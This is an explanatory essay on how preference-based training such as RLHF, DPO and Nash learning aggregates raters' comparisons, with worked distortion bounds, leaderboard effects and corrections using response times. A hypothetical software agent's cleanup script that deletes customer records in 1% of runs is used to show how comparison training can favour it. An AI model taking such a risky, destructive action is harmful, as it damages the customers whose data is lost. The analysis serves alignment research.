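When there are many possible responses, standard training favors those with a high Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the comparison pool. If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, the policy always gives the response with the highest score, the Borda winner. Let W be the average utility of the Borda winner, X the average utility of the best response, and M the average utility of the pool.

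The average Borda score in the pool is one half, so the winner's score is at least one half. By the upper bound, M is therefore at most 2.53 W. The best response can't have a higher Borda score than the winner, so its lower bound can't exceed the winner's upper bound:

0.5 + 0.493 X − 1.25 M ≤ 0.5 + 1.25 W − 0.493 M

Replacing M with its largest possible value, 2.53 W, gives X ≤ 6.42 W. The argument uses the factor K twice, so the limit is K². Gölz and colleagues don't prove that the loss can get this large, but they do construct populations in which standard training does worse than K:

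| β | K, which no method can guarantee to beat | Worst case for standard training is at least | And at most K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, K is close to β/2 and the values in the third column approach β. DPO has the same figures as standard reward learning because the two methods produce the same policies in this setting.

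The extra loss comes from the choice of opponents. Here is one of the populations behind the third column, with β = 5:

| | Utility for 2.5% of raters | Utility for 1.9% | Utility for 95.6% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 0.034 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0098 |

A ties with B and beats C with 50.9% of the vote, while C beats B with 50.01%. If B makes up 99% of the pool, nearly all comparisons are against B, so C's tiny lead over B gives it the highest Borda score, even though A beats C directly and has 3.4 times C's average utility.

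### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this dependence on the pool. Instead of fitting one score per response, it treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy generates a response, and the policy whose response a rater prefers wins. The goal is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy.

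Such a policy always exists if policies may randomise. Suppose A beats B with 60% of the vote, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 55%. Any policy that always gives the same answer loses to one of the others. A policy that answers A with probability 4/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 2/7 does not lose to any of them, because A, B and C each win exactly half of their comparisons against it.

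Voting theorists had already studied this idea as *maximal lotteries*. Halpern and colleagues trace it to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result, although near-copies can. For a short list of responses, the lottery can be calculated with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Language models have far too many possible responses for that, so developers approximate the lottery through *self-play*, training the policy against versions of itself.

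Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, K. The proof needs only one use of the upper bound. Let N be the average utility of the Nash policy and X that of the best policy. Since the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, it does so against the best policy too. At β = 5 this gives

0.5 ≤ 0.5 + 1.25 N − 0.493 X

so X is at most 2.53 N. Standard training needs a second step because its winner has only been tested against the pool, which may say little about how it compares with the best response.

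Nash learning doesn't make up for the shortage of information, though. In the 70–30 example, with raters who choose reliably or nearly so, the Nash policy always answers A, just as standard training does. Nash learning can also do worse than standard training for some populations, even though its worst case is better. In the earlier 60/40 example, standard training chose B, while Nash learning would choose A, the Condorcet winner. Where the minority had more at stake, choosing A lowers average utility, as majority labels did.

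### When the policy must stay near the reference model

So far the policy could move any distance from the reference model. In practice a penalty limits how far it moves, and Gölz and colleagues show that this limit can make standard training much worse. When the trained policy is compared with the best policy within the same distance of the reference model, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β.

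Their construction looks like this at β = 10:

| | Utility for 0.045% of raters | Utility for everyone else | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 |

The comparison pool consists almost entirely of C, while the reference model almost always answers A or B, with equal probability. Raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, but they hardly ever see that pair. Against C, B wins 0.050% of comparisons and A wins 0.035%, because the tiny minority who love B raise its win rate more than the majority's slight preference for A raises A's. The reward model therefore scores C highest, then B, then A.

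Without the limit on distance, the error would be harmless because the policy would move to C, the best response. But C is so rare in the reference model that the policy can't reach it within the limit. The policy can move freely between A and B, and it moves to B, whose average utility is 220 times lower than A's. In this construction the ratio is e^β/(10β), which is about 3 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10 and 21,800 at β = 15.

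Nash learning would choose A here, because A only has to beat the rivals within the limit. The proof of Nash learning's guarantee works for any closed set of policies that includes every mixture of its members, so the distortion is still at most K. The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, if the resulting policy is compared only with policies no further from the reference model than it is.

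The exponential loss needs extreme conditions. At β = 10, raters must see C more than about 3,100 times as often as either A or B, or the reward model will rank A above B. The reference model must also give C an almost impossibly small probability. With a KL limit of 1, the value used in the full proof, and a pool made up almost entirely of C, the ratio is about 111 when that probability is 10^(−300). At 10^(−20), the policy can move some probability to C and keeps more on A, so the ratio falls to about 3.6.

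In a 2026 reply that shares an author with the original paper, Oko and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in general terms. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the reference model produces. They study a version of standard training that clips the rewards, which limits extreme values. In a case they describe as representative, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the difference between the logarithm of a response's probability in the pool and the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. In the example with a probability of 10^(−20), B is about 46.

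If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible apart from the constant. This answers a question Gölz and colleagues left open. In their plain-language summary, Oko and colleagues conclude that the loss from a mismatch is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that disagreement between raters doesn't usually make RLHF fail.

The result is more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons between responses from the model they are about to tune than for anyone who reuses an old dataset of responses from other models. Matching the model's overall response frequencies isn't enough if some responses are paired with each other more often than chance would suggest. Gölz and colleagues prove that with such correlated pairs, standard training can have unlimited distortion at any β above zero.

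### Leaderboards built from comparisons

The same calculations apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes and ranks language models by score. The language models take the place of responses, and utility varies with both the visitor and the task.

Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may therefore be much less useful on average than another model on the list. At β = 5, the worst-case ratio is between 3.48 and 6.42 if the site pairs models independently. We can see how this could happen by replacing the raters in the impossibility proof with tasks. One model might be the only one that can do a valuable 2.5% of tasks, while all its rivals are very slightly more pleasant to use for the rest. Every match between the first model and a rival would be a tie, although the first model would be worth 2.5 times as much on average.

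Chatbot Arena's matchmaking adds another risk because the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. The result about correlated pairs means that such a schedule could, in principle, make the loss unlimited, though it doesn't show that the site's actual schedule has done so. Gölz and colleagues suggest maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule as alternatives but leave open whether they would give better rankings. Maximal lotteries would at least keep the guarantee of K under any schedule in which every pair of models sometimes meets. Separate rankings for different kinds of task would help more in the specialist example, since the specialised model would come first in its own category.

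### How much the bounds reveal about real training

All these figures describe worst cases, and the populations that produce them are unusual. In the impossibility proof, nearly everyone gets almost nothing from any response. S has 2.53 times the average utility of the others, but the difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making ε larger gives a smaller ratio and a larger difference. The earlier tie between A and B, with averages of 0.42 and 0.20, is close to the largest absolute difference possible for a tied pair at β = 5, which is about 0.21. The largest difference is 0.02 at β = 1 and 0.32 at β = 10. The losses at the higher values of β are substantial, but the proofs don't show how often real disagreements come close to these worst cases.

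The absolute figures have another advantage, which is that they don't depend on where zero is. Adding the same amount to a rater's utilities for every response changes no votes, but it does change the ratio. In the rescaled 70–30 example, suppose that B is worth 0.75 to the majority instead of 0, and A is worth 1 instead of 0.25:

| | Utility for 70 raters | Utility for 30 raters | Average utility |
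|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |

The votes and the difference of 0.125 between the averages are the same as before, but the ratio has fallen from 1.71 to 1.18. A ratio is only meaningful if zero has a fixed meaning, such as "no use at all". Even then, the framework leaves out responses that are worse than useless, because it doesn't allow negative utilities. Moving zero down to the worst possible harm would include them, but it would also make most ordinary differences look small as ratios.

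The value of β is uncertain too. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. That implies β = log(99/1) ≈ 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. But the 1% is only an illustration. An error rate of 10% would give β = 2.2 and a distortion of 1.37, while 0.1% would give β = 6.9 and a distortion of 3.46.

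More reliable raters therefore make the guarantee weaker, because it depends on raters making more errors when less is at stake. The evidence discussed earlier casts doubt on that assumption. If raters' errors are unrelated to the stakes, or if they never make any, the bounds no longer apply. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), with no assumptions about utilities, any voting rule that always picks the same winner from the same votes has unbounded distortion. With many voters, the best randomised rule is to ignore the votes and choose at random.

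That paper gets better results by instead assuming that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with no negative weights or feature values. The limits then depend on the number of features instead of the number of responses, so adding a duplicate response doesn't weaken them. This suits language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways, although describing a response realistically may take a great many features.

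Assuming unlimited data is a more ordinary simplification. For Nash learning, the additional error from a finite sample shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of raters, and more slowly when some responses rarely appear. Real reward models must also generalise across prompts, and Gölz and colleagues leave the effect of that on distortion for future work.

A limit on the overall loss also doesn't limit the loss for any particular group. In the first version of the rescaled 70–30 example, the Nash policy always answers A. The population's average utility is 0.175 out of a possible 0.3, which is within the guarantee, but the minority gets 0 out of a possible 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes the total shortfall from what each participant or group contributes to it.

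*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one method can achieve the optimal guarantee within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Its premise is that chatbots with user accounts often have access to a person's settings, instructions and past conversations, so a policy can give different people different mixtures of responses. In the 70–30 example, a policy that recognised the two groups would give A to the majority and B to the minority. The average utility would be 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475, compared with 0.3 for the best single answer.

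## Policies with variable outcomes and rare disasters

A policy's results can vary even when one person judges all of them. Suppose a software agent can free up space on a server in two ways. Policy C runs a quick script. In 99% of cases the outcome is worth 10 units of utility, but in the other 1% the script deletes customer records, and the outcome is worth −10,000. Policy D checks each file first, and its outcome is always worth 9. A rater who sees one outcome from each policy, and always picks the better one, chooses C 99% of the time. But C's mean utility is

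0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90.1

Hesitant choices moved the earlier 70–30 vote towards the mean, but they would hardly help here. C still wins more than half of the comparisons unless β is below about 0.02. At that β, a rater would choose an outcome worth 10 over one worth 9 only 50.5% of the time.

Comparisons undervalue rare windfalls in the same way, as with the earlier policy that earns 1,000 units once in a hundred tries.

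The problem arises only if the agent can't get the good outcomes without risking the bad ones. If deleting the records were a separate response, that response would lose its comparisons and training would make it rarer. But the agent can't tell in advance which run of the script will delete them, so it has to accept all of C's outcomes or none of them.

### Winning more often and having the higher median

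C's median outcome is 10, higher than D's 9. Against a policy whose outcome never changes, winning more than half the time means having the higher median, apart from ties and even splits.

When both policies vary, this can fail. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example based on a classic puzzle about dice. Each policy has three equally likely outcomes:

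| Policy | Outcomes | Mean | Median | Beats, with 5 wins in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 | F |
| F | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 | G |
| G | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 | E |

E beats F although F has the higher median. The slogan still holds in its version about *differences*, because the nine possible differences, E's outcome minus F's, have a median of +1. But the three policies form a cycle, so that version doesn't identify a best one. A single rater with consistent preferences is enough to produce this cycle, unlike the earlier Condorcet cycles, which came from raters who disagreed.

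Researchers have used the rule "prefer the policy that wins more often" since at least 2012. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists such cycles as a crucial weakness of the rule, because they can leave the best policy undefined. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem by assuming that whenever one policy has a higher mean than another, its win rate exceeds one half by at least a fixed multiple of the difference in means. This holds, for example, if the probability of choosing an outcome rises linearly with its advantage. The assumption fails for C and D, because D's mean is 99.1 higher but D wins only 1% of the time.

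### Training on the win rate itself

Whether training favours C depends partly on what it maximises. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe several methods with one objective:

average of Ψ(probability that the response beats a rival) − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The rival comes from the comparison pool, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the objective has the same solution as standard reward learning and DPO. If Ψ(q) = q, which Azar and colleagues call the identity form, training maximises the win rate itself.

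Suppose the pool and the reference model both contain C and D in equal amounts. If a comparison of a policy with itself counts as half a win, C's win rate against the pool is 74.5% and D's is 25.5%. With λ at 0.1, training on the identity form multiplies the odds of C by e^4.9, so the agent chooses C 99.3% of the time. The result would be the same if C's worst outcome were worth 8 instead of −10,000, because losing by one unit and by 10,009 both count as one loss.

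Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is nevertheless the right way to judge a preference-trained model. They set two conditions for any measure of quality:

- When there is one prompt and each model has one fixed response, the measure must rise with the probability that raters choose the model's response.
- When prompts, responses or opponents vary, the measure must average over them in the proportions in which they occur.

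They prove that only the win rate and its variants meet both conditions. The variants apply an increasing function to each choice probability before averaging.

The theorem applies to measures that use only the comparisons. It explains why those measures don't reflect how severe a disaster is, but it doesn't show that a developer should ignore that severity. Someone who knows how much harm deleting records causes has information that the comparisons lack.

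One of the variants could in principle reverse the result. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the function log(q / (1 − q)) converts each choice probability back into a utility difference. The average difference over C's outcomes is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,009 = −99.1, so D wins. But this requires knowing the probability that the rater would choose the deleted records, which is about e^(−10,009), too small to estimate in practice.

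Azar and colleagues consider it a disadvantage that the logarithmic form rewards small changes in win rates near 100% as much as large changes near 50%. For example, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. This sensitivity is useful for rare disasters, because any information about their size lies in win rates very close to 0% or 100%.

The choice of objective may matter less in practice than in theory. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, the success of the optimisation predicted performance better than the form of the win rate being maximised did.

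### Averaging the scores of single outcomes

The other method is to fit a reward model to single outcomes and train the policy to maximise its average score. This maximises mean utility if the scores equal utilities, up to a change of scale and an added constant.

Training for the highest average score can produce a different policy from win-rate training even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 2.20 and 0.69. The policy must either always give the third response or give the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the third response beats it in 50 comparisons out of 99. Without this restriction, both methods would always choose the response that scores 2.20.

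The reward model also has to score the outcomes separately. If it receives only the agent's script but not its results, it learns that C beats D 99% of the time and gives C a lead of log 99, or about 4.6. That lead doesn't reflect how bad the deletions are, because the win rate counts each one only as a loss.

Suppose it does score outcomes. D has the higher average score if

0.01 × (score of 9 − score of the disaster) > 0.99 × (score of 10 − score of 9)

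so the gap between 9 and the disaster must be more than 99 times the gap between 10 and 9. The true ratio is 10,009, which leaves room for a hundredfold error. Even so, comparisons may not contain enough information to get this right.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons of single outcomes can fail to identify the better action, even when raters choose with perfect reliability. In their example, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average, but it would be worse by 0.5 if the win were 9. A rater who compares single outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so no amount of data can show which action to take. Such comparisons reveal *ordinal* utility, the order of the outcomes,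 while choosing between gambles requires *cardinal* utility, which includes the sizes of the differences.

A reward model fitted to such data still assigns each outcome a specific score. Suppose a reliable rater compares each pair of the outcomes 10, 9 and −10,000 equally often, and the developer adds a penalty on the squares of the scores to keep them finite. The rater always prefers the higher value, so the data are symmetric around the middle outcome, and the best fit puts the score for 9 exactly halfway between the other two. The two gaps are equal, far short of the required ratio of 99, so the policy trained on these scores chooses C. If an outcome worth 8 replaced the disaster, it would get the same score.

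Knox and colleagues propose that raters may judge which decision was better given the odds, rather than which outcome was better. Such a rater would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe action when the prize is 9. The votes would then follow the mean, if raters know the odds and can work out which action is better. Knox and colleagues found that this account predicted people's choices better than the usual one. But their task involved no chance events, so the result doesn't show whether people ignore good and bad luck.

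### Disasters that lose every comparison

If the rater's choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the size of the gap between two outcomes does affect how often the rater chooses the worse one. At β = 1 the rater chooses 10 over 9 in 73% of comparisons, so a reward model can easily learn that the gap is 1. D then needs a gap of more than 99 between 9 and the disaster.

Suppose the disaster appears in 1,000 comparisons with an outcome worth 9 and loses all of them. If its true win rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be 5%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. The corresponding score gap is

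log(0.997 / 0.003) ≈ 5.8

The gap is therefore probably larger than 5.8, but the data can't show whether it is 6 or 600. With a gap of 6, the disaster would win about one comparison in 400, and 8% of datasets this size would contain no wins, compared with practically all of them if the gap were 600.

Each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons raises the lower bound on the gap by only 2.3, so 100,000 straight losses would raise it to about 10.4. Showing that the gap exceeds 99 would take roughly 3 × 10⁴³ comparisons. The disaster also has to occur before anyone can compare it, and the script goes wrong only once in a hundred runs, so even the first 1,000 comparisons require about 100,000 runs of C.

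Careless mistakes make this worse. If the rater clicks the wrong button 1% of the time, the disaster wins about 1% of its comparisons, and the fitted gap is about 4.6 no matter how much data there is or how bad the disaster was.

With no mistakes, the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it was for majority labels. Azar and colleagues point out that the tuned policy would then never give the losing response, whatever the penalty λ. This seems right for disastrous responses, but it also happens to harmless ones when there are few comparisons. A response that raters prefer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning all of its first three comparisons, and its rival then appears infinitely worse.

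In practice, developers limit the scores. Azar and colleagues describe standard reward models as *underfitted* in these cases, meaning that the gaps between their scores are smaller than fitting the data alone would produce. They consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference model, and warn that DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. For an outcome that lost every comparison, the learned gap therefore depends mainly on the penalty and on when training stops, rather than on how much harm the outcome does.

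### Scores learned from the best of several samples

Developers often build comparisons by sampling several responses to a prompt, marking the best as "chosen" and taking one of the others as "rejected". Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such data. They assume that whoever picks the best response is always right, and they begin with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model. The fitted score of a response y is then

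r(y) = log(probability that y is the best of N samples / probability that y is a single sample) + constant

Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that are strictly worse. The best of N samples is y if all N are no better than y, but not all are strictly worse, which has the probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. When every individual response is rare, the score is close to

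(N − 1) × log F(y) + constant

The formula uses a response's rank among the model's responses but not its utility. If all the responses below the median became a thousand times worse without changing order, the scores would stay the same.

To apply this to C and D, suppose the samples are outcomes, of which 50% are worth 10, 49% are worth 9 and 1% are the disaster:

| Samples (N) | Score gap between 10 and 9 | Score gap between 9 and the disaster | Ratio |
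|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 58.7 | 5.3 |

Taking more samples makes both gaps larger, but their ratio never rises above 5.6. A policy trained on these scores would choose D only if the ratio were more than 99, so it chooses C at every N.

The ratio depends on the mix of samples. If 98% of them are 9 and 1% are 10, the ratio at N = 4 is 9.9 instead of 4.4, although the values of the outcomes haven't changed. The Borda scores discussed earlier also depend on the mix, since they count how many responses a rater places between two others.

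When the rejected response comes from the same set of N samples, as it usually does, there is no such formula. The chosen response is always the better one, so any given pair is always judged the same way and the best-fitting gaps are again infinite. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the developer limits the scores, the gaps approach those of the simplified case as N increases. If the selector sometimes picked the second-best response when it was nearly as good, the choices would carry some information about how much better one response is than another. The theorem does not account for this.

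Because the result depends on the mix of sampled responses, developers can choose that mix deliberately. For safety training, Pukdee and colleagues recommend including many responses that are mediocre but not dangerous, because these widen the gap between harmful and acceptable ones. In a test on a public safety dataset with N = 4, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy most clearly, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Accuracy here means putting pairs in the right order, so the test doesn't show that the gaps became proportional to harm. A developer who widens the gaps this way adds a judgement about severity that the comparisons don't contain.

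### Preferences that no reward function represents

Better estimates of the scores would help only if the developer's goal is an average of scores. Some goals, such as choosing the policy with the higher median, are not. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 10 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, so their medians are 5 and 0. Suppose both policies then get the same 20% chance of earning 10 at the start, and otherwise continue as before. The first policy's median is still 5, but the second now earns 10 with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, so its median rises to 10 and it becomes the preferred policy.

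The ranking of two policies by average score cannot reverse in this way. Whatever score each outcome has, the change turns each policy's average into 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the score given to the outcome 10, which keeps the two policies in the same order. So no reward function on outcomes has averages that always rank policies by their medians.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that there may be no best policy even if a person can rank all possible distributions of outcomes without contradicting themselves. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another problem, which does not involve chance. Two policies may differ only in what they would do in a situation that neither ever reaches. A developer might accept only one of them, but a reward function that scores what actually happens gives both the same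 average.

Preferences may also fail to fit a reward function because they form cycles. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) mentions a person who compares robots by position, speed and stability and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Suppose robot A ranks first in position, second in speed and third in stability, robot B ranks third, first and second, and robot C ranks second, third and first. The person then prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

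Colaço Carr and colleagues give each pair of outcomes a *preference margin*, a number for how strongly the person prefers one to the other, instead of scoring each outcome separately. A reward function can represent the margins only if the margin of A over C always equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. For tasks that continue indefinitely, the researchers prove that, under a standard technical condition, some policy has an average margin of at least zero against every other policy. Nash learning aims for the same kind of solution. The policy may choose actions at random, but it needs to consider only the current situation, not the history. The computation needed to find such a policy exactly grows polynomially with the numbers of situations and actions, as it does for ordinary rewards.

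A method that uses pairwise margins instead of a reward function can still favor either the mean or the win rate, depending on how the margins are defined. If each margin is the utility difference, C's average margin over D is −99.1, so D is the better policy. If each margin is the probability of winning minus one half, C's average margin is +0.49, which favors C. A developer who has only "chosen" and "rejected" labels can estimate margins based on the probability of winning, but not utility differences.

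### What experiments measure

Few experiments report the mean, median and worst outcomes of the same preference-trained policies. *PAWS* (2026), for example, tests preference-learning methods on tasks such as opening a door or closing a tap, and reports success rates and mean returns. The methods rank in largely the same order on both measures. With 500 comparisons, one version of the paper's own method earned a mean return of 1,819 on the door task, while the weakest method earned 970. These averages don't show whether typical attempts earned close to the mean or whether most did better and a few failed badly.

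Studies of language models often use comparisons for testing as well as for training. Munos and colleagues tested their summarisation models by having another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries in pairs. C would score 99% against D in such a test.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for bad outcomes in training by using *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over a policy's worst outcomes, such as the lowest 1% or 5%. For C, the average is −10,000 over the worst 1% and −1,992 over the worst 5%. For D, both averages are 9. But the method takes the reward model as given, so it treats the outcomes with the lowest learned scores as the worst. With the best-of-four scores above, focusing on the worst 1% would correctly choose D. It would also choose D if C's worst outcome were worth 8, although C would then have the higher mean.

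A direct test would need many runs on tasks with known utilities and rare, severe failures. Ten runs of C would include no deletion 90% of the time, and a hundred runs would include none 37% of the time. Even after 10,000 runs, the standard error of C's estimated mean would be about 10 units, which is ten times the difference between C's usual outcome and D's.

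## Information that lets a reward model recover the average

Even an unlimited number of anonymous votes can't identify average utility in general. Developers can also record, for example, how long each choice took, which choices came from the same person, or how much better the rater thought the chosen response was. Each kind of data helps only if people behave in a particular way.

### Response times

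People who strongly prefer one option tend to choose it quickly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to estimate average utility from anonymous votes, even if each rater votes only once.

They rely on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological account of how people choose between two options. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and moves up and down at random. On average it moves at a rate equal to the rater's utility difference d, which is the *drift*. The rater chooses A when the total reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. This gives

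P(the rater chooses A) = σ(2bd)

average time = (b/d) × tanh(bd)

where tanh(bd), the hyperbolic tangent, equals the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. The first formula is the earlier one for an unreliable rater with β = 2b, so the model adds response times to the Bradley–Terry account without changing the choices.

In the 70–30 example at β = 1, the boundary is 0.5. The 70 raters who gain 1 unit from A take 0.23 units of time to vote on average, and the 30 who lose 4 units take 0.12. A still wins 51.7% of the votes. But votes for B take 0.16 units of time on average and votes for A take 0.23, which suggests that some of B's supporters care more.

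To turn the times into an estimate, Echenique and colleagues count each vote for A as +1 and each vote for B as −1, and multiply it by a weight that depends on the time t:

estimated mean utility difference = average over votes of (±1) × w(t)

Fast votes get large weights. When b is 0.5, a vote cast after 0.05 units of time gets a weight of 8, one cast after 0.1 units gets 3, and one cast after 0.5 units gets less than 0.01.

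Without weights, the votes of a rater with utility difference d average tanh(bd), which stays between −1 and 1 however large d is. To recover d, the weights must average d / tanh(bd). Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth function of response time has this average for every d. In the model, a rater's choice and response time are independent once d is fixed, so the weighted votes average d. In the 70–30 example, the majority's votes average 0.46 and their weights 2.16, which multiply to 1. The minority's averages are −0.96 and 4.15, which multiply to −4. The overall estimate is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, the true mean.

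The method removes the limit of one vote per rater and doesn't need symmetric disagreement.

The developer still has to find b. Choices can't reveal it, because they depend only on the product bd, but the fastest answers can. For large λ,

b ≈ −log(average of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ)

As λ grows, the average depends increasingly on the fastest answers, and how rare those are depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. The formula converges slowly, so Echenique and colleagues combine its values at λ and 4λ to cancel the largest error term. For 5,000 votes, they would set λ to about 25. With that setting and a true boundary of 0.5 in the 70–30 population, the simple formula gives 0.35 and the combined one gives 0.48, before any sampling error.

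### How well response times work

Echenique and colleagues ran simulations that follow the drift-diffusion model, using several distributions of preferences and repeating each test 50 times. As the number of votes grew, the error of standard training stopped falling at a level above zero, but the error of the response-time method kept falling. The response-time method did only moderately worse when the boundary had to be estimated than when it was known.

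They also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, with one weight for the size of the reward and one for the delay. They then averaged the 98 pairs of weights and tested how closely each method could recover the direction of that average from anonymous choices. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the response-time method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, an error of less than 4 degrees, while standard training levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of between 6 and 7 degrees.

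The gain is small because standard training was already close. The target also came from choices, so the experiment can't show whether response times measure how much people gain or lose. Choosing between two amounts of money takes much less reading than choosing between two chatbot responses.

Reading time is a serious problem for the method. If every rater spends the same fixed time reading, a modified formula can estimate that time and subtract it. Echenique and colleagues leave random or varying reading times to future work, but they suggest treating the extra time needed to compare longer responses as another feature that affects the drift. If reading takes a minute and deciding takes two seconds, though, small differences in reading speed could hide the signal.

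Raters may also differ in how cautious they are, and so have different boundaries. The estimate of b then approaches the lowest boundary in the population, not the average, so the votes of more cautious raters count for too little. For example, a rater with a boundary of 1 and a utility difference of 1 should contribute 1 on average, but contributes only about 0.12 if the developer uses a boundary of 0.5. Estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people using the same interface, would help if caution is similar within groups.

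Careless clicks are also a risk, because the method gives the fastest votes the largest weights. With b at 0.5, a click after 0.01 units of time would have a weight of 48.

Even if a rater fits the model perfectly, their drift may not match how much the difference between the responses matters. A serious error that is hard to spot, as in Xing's example, produces slow votes that look like a weak preference, while an obvious spelling mistake produces quick votes that look like a strong one.

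Response times take almost no effort to record and don't require the developer to know who voted. Standard preference datasets don't include them yet, so testing the method on language models would require new data.

### Two comparisons from the same rater

Knowing which votes came from the same person makes it possible to measure disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this to correct DPO, which in effect treats the win rate as the choice probability of one average rater. With β at 1, a closer approximation is

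win rate ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

where m is the mean utility difference, V is the variance of the raters' differences, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. If m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement brings the win rate closer to one half. The correction increases the gap between the scores to compensate.

Let p be a rater's probability of choosing A over B. If each rater judged the pair twice, with independent errors, the share who chose A both times would be the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p from that share gives the variance of p, and dividing the variance by the squared slope of the logistic function at m gives an approximate V. Raters don't have to judge the same pair twice, because the paper trains a model to predict both answers from any two comparisons by one person, then gives it the same pair twice.

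Suppose half the raters gain 2 units from A and the other half lose 1, so the mean difference is 0.5. A wins 57.5% of the votes, and standard training gives it a lead of 0.30. The correction raises the lead to 0.51, very close to the mean difference of 0.5.

In the 70–30 example, though, the correction makes the error worse. The mean difference is −0.5, standard training at β = 1 gives A a lead of 0.07, and the corrected lead is 0.12. The correction accounts for the spread of raters' differences but not their skew. When the estimated variance is below 4, the correction can't change which of two responses comes first, but it can still change the order among many responses, because disagreement about one response shrinks its lead over the others.

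The paper tested this in a simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of rater. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the three types, although responses on either side of it had higher average utility. The corrected version favoured those responses. Making the correction stronger than the theoretical recommendation improved the result further, so a developer may have to tune its strength.

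### One vote from every type of rater

If developers could divide people into equally common types and get one vote from each type on every pair, they could recover the average from the pairs on which all the types agree.

Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a rater's odds of choosing A over B are e^d, where d is the rater's utility for A minus their utility for B. If one rater of each type votes and the vote is unanimous, the odds that it favours A are the product of the individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the utility differences, and dividing it by the number of types gives the mean difference. The paper uses this result in a version of the DPO loss that ignores every pair on which the raters disagree.

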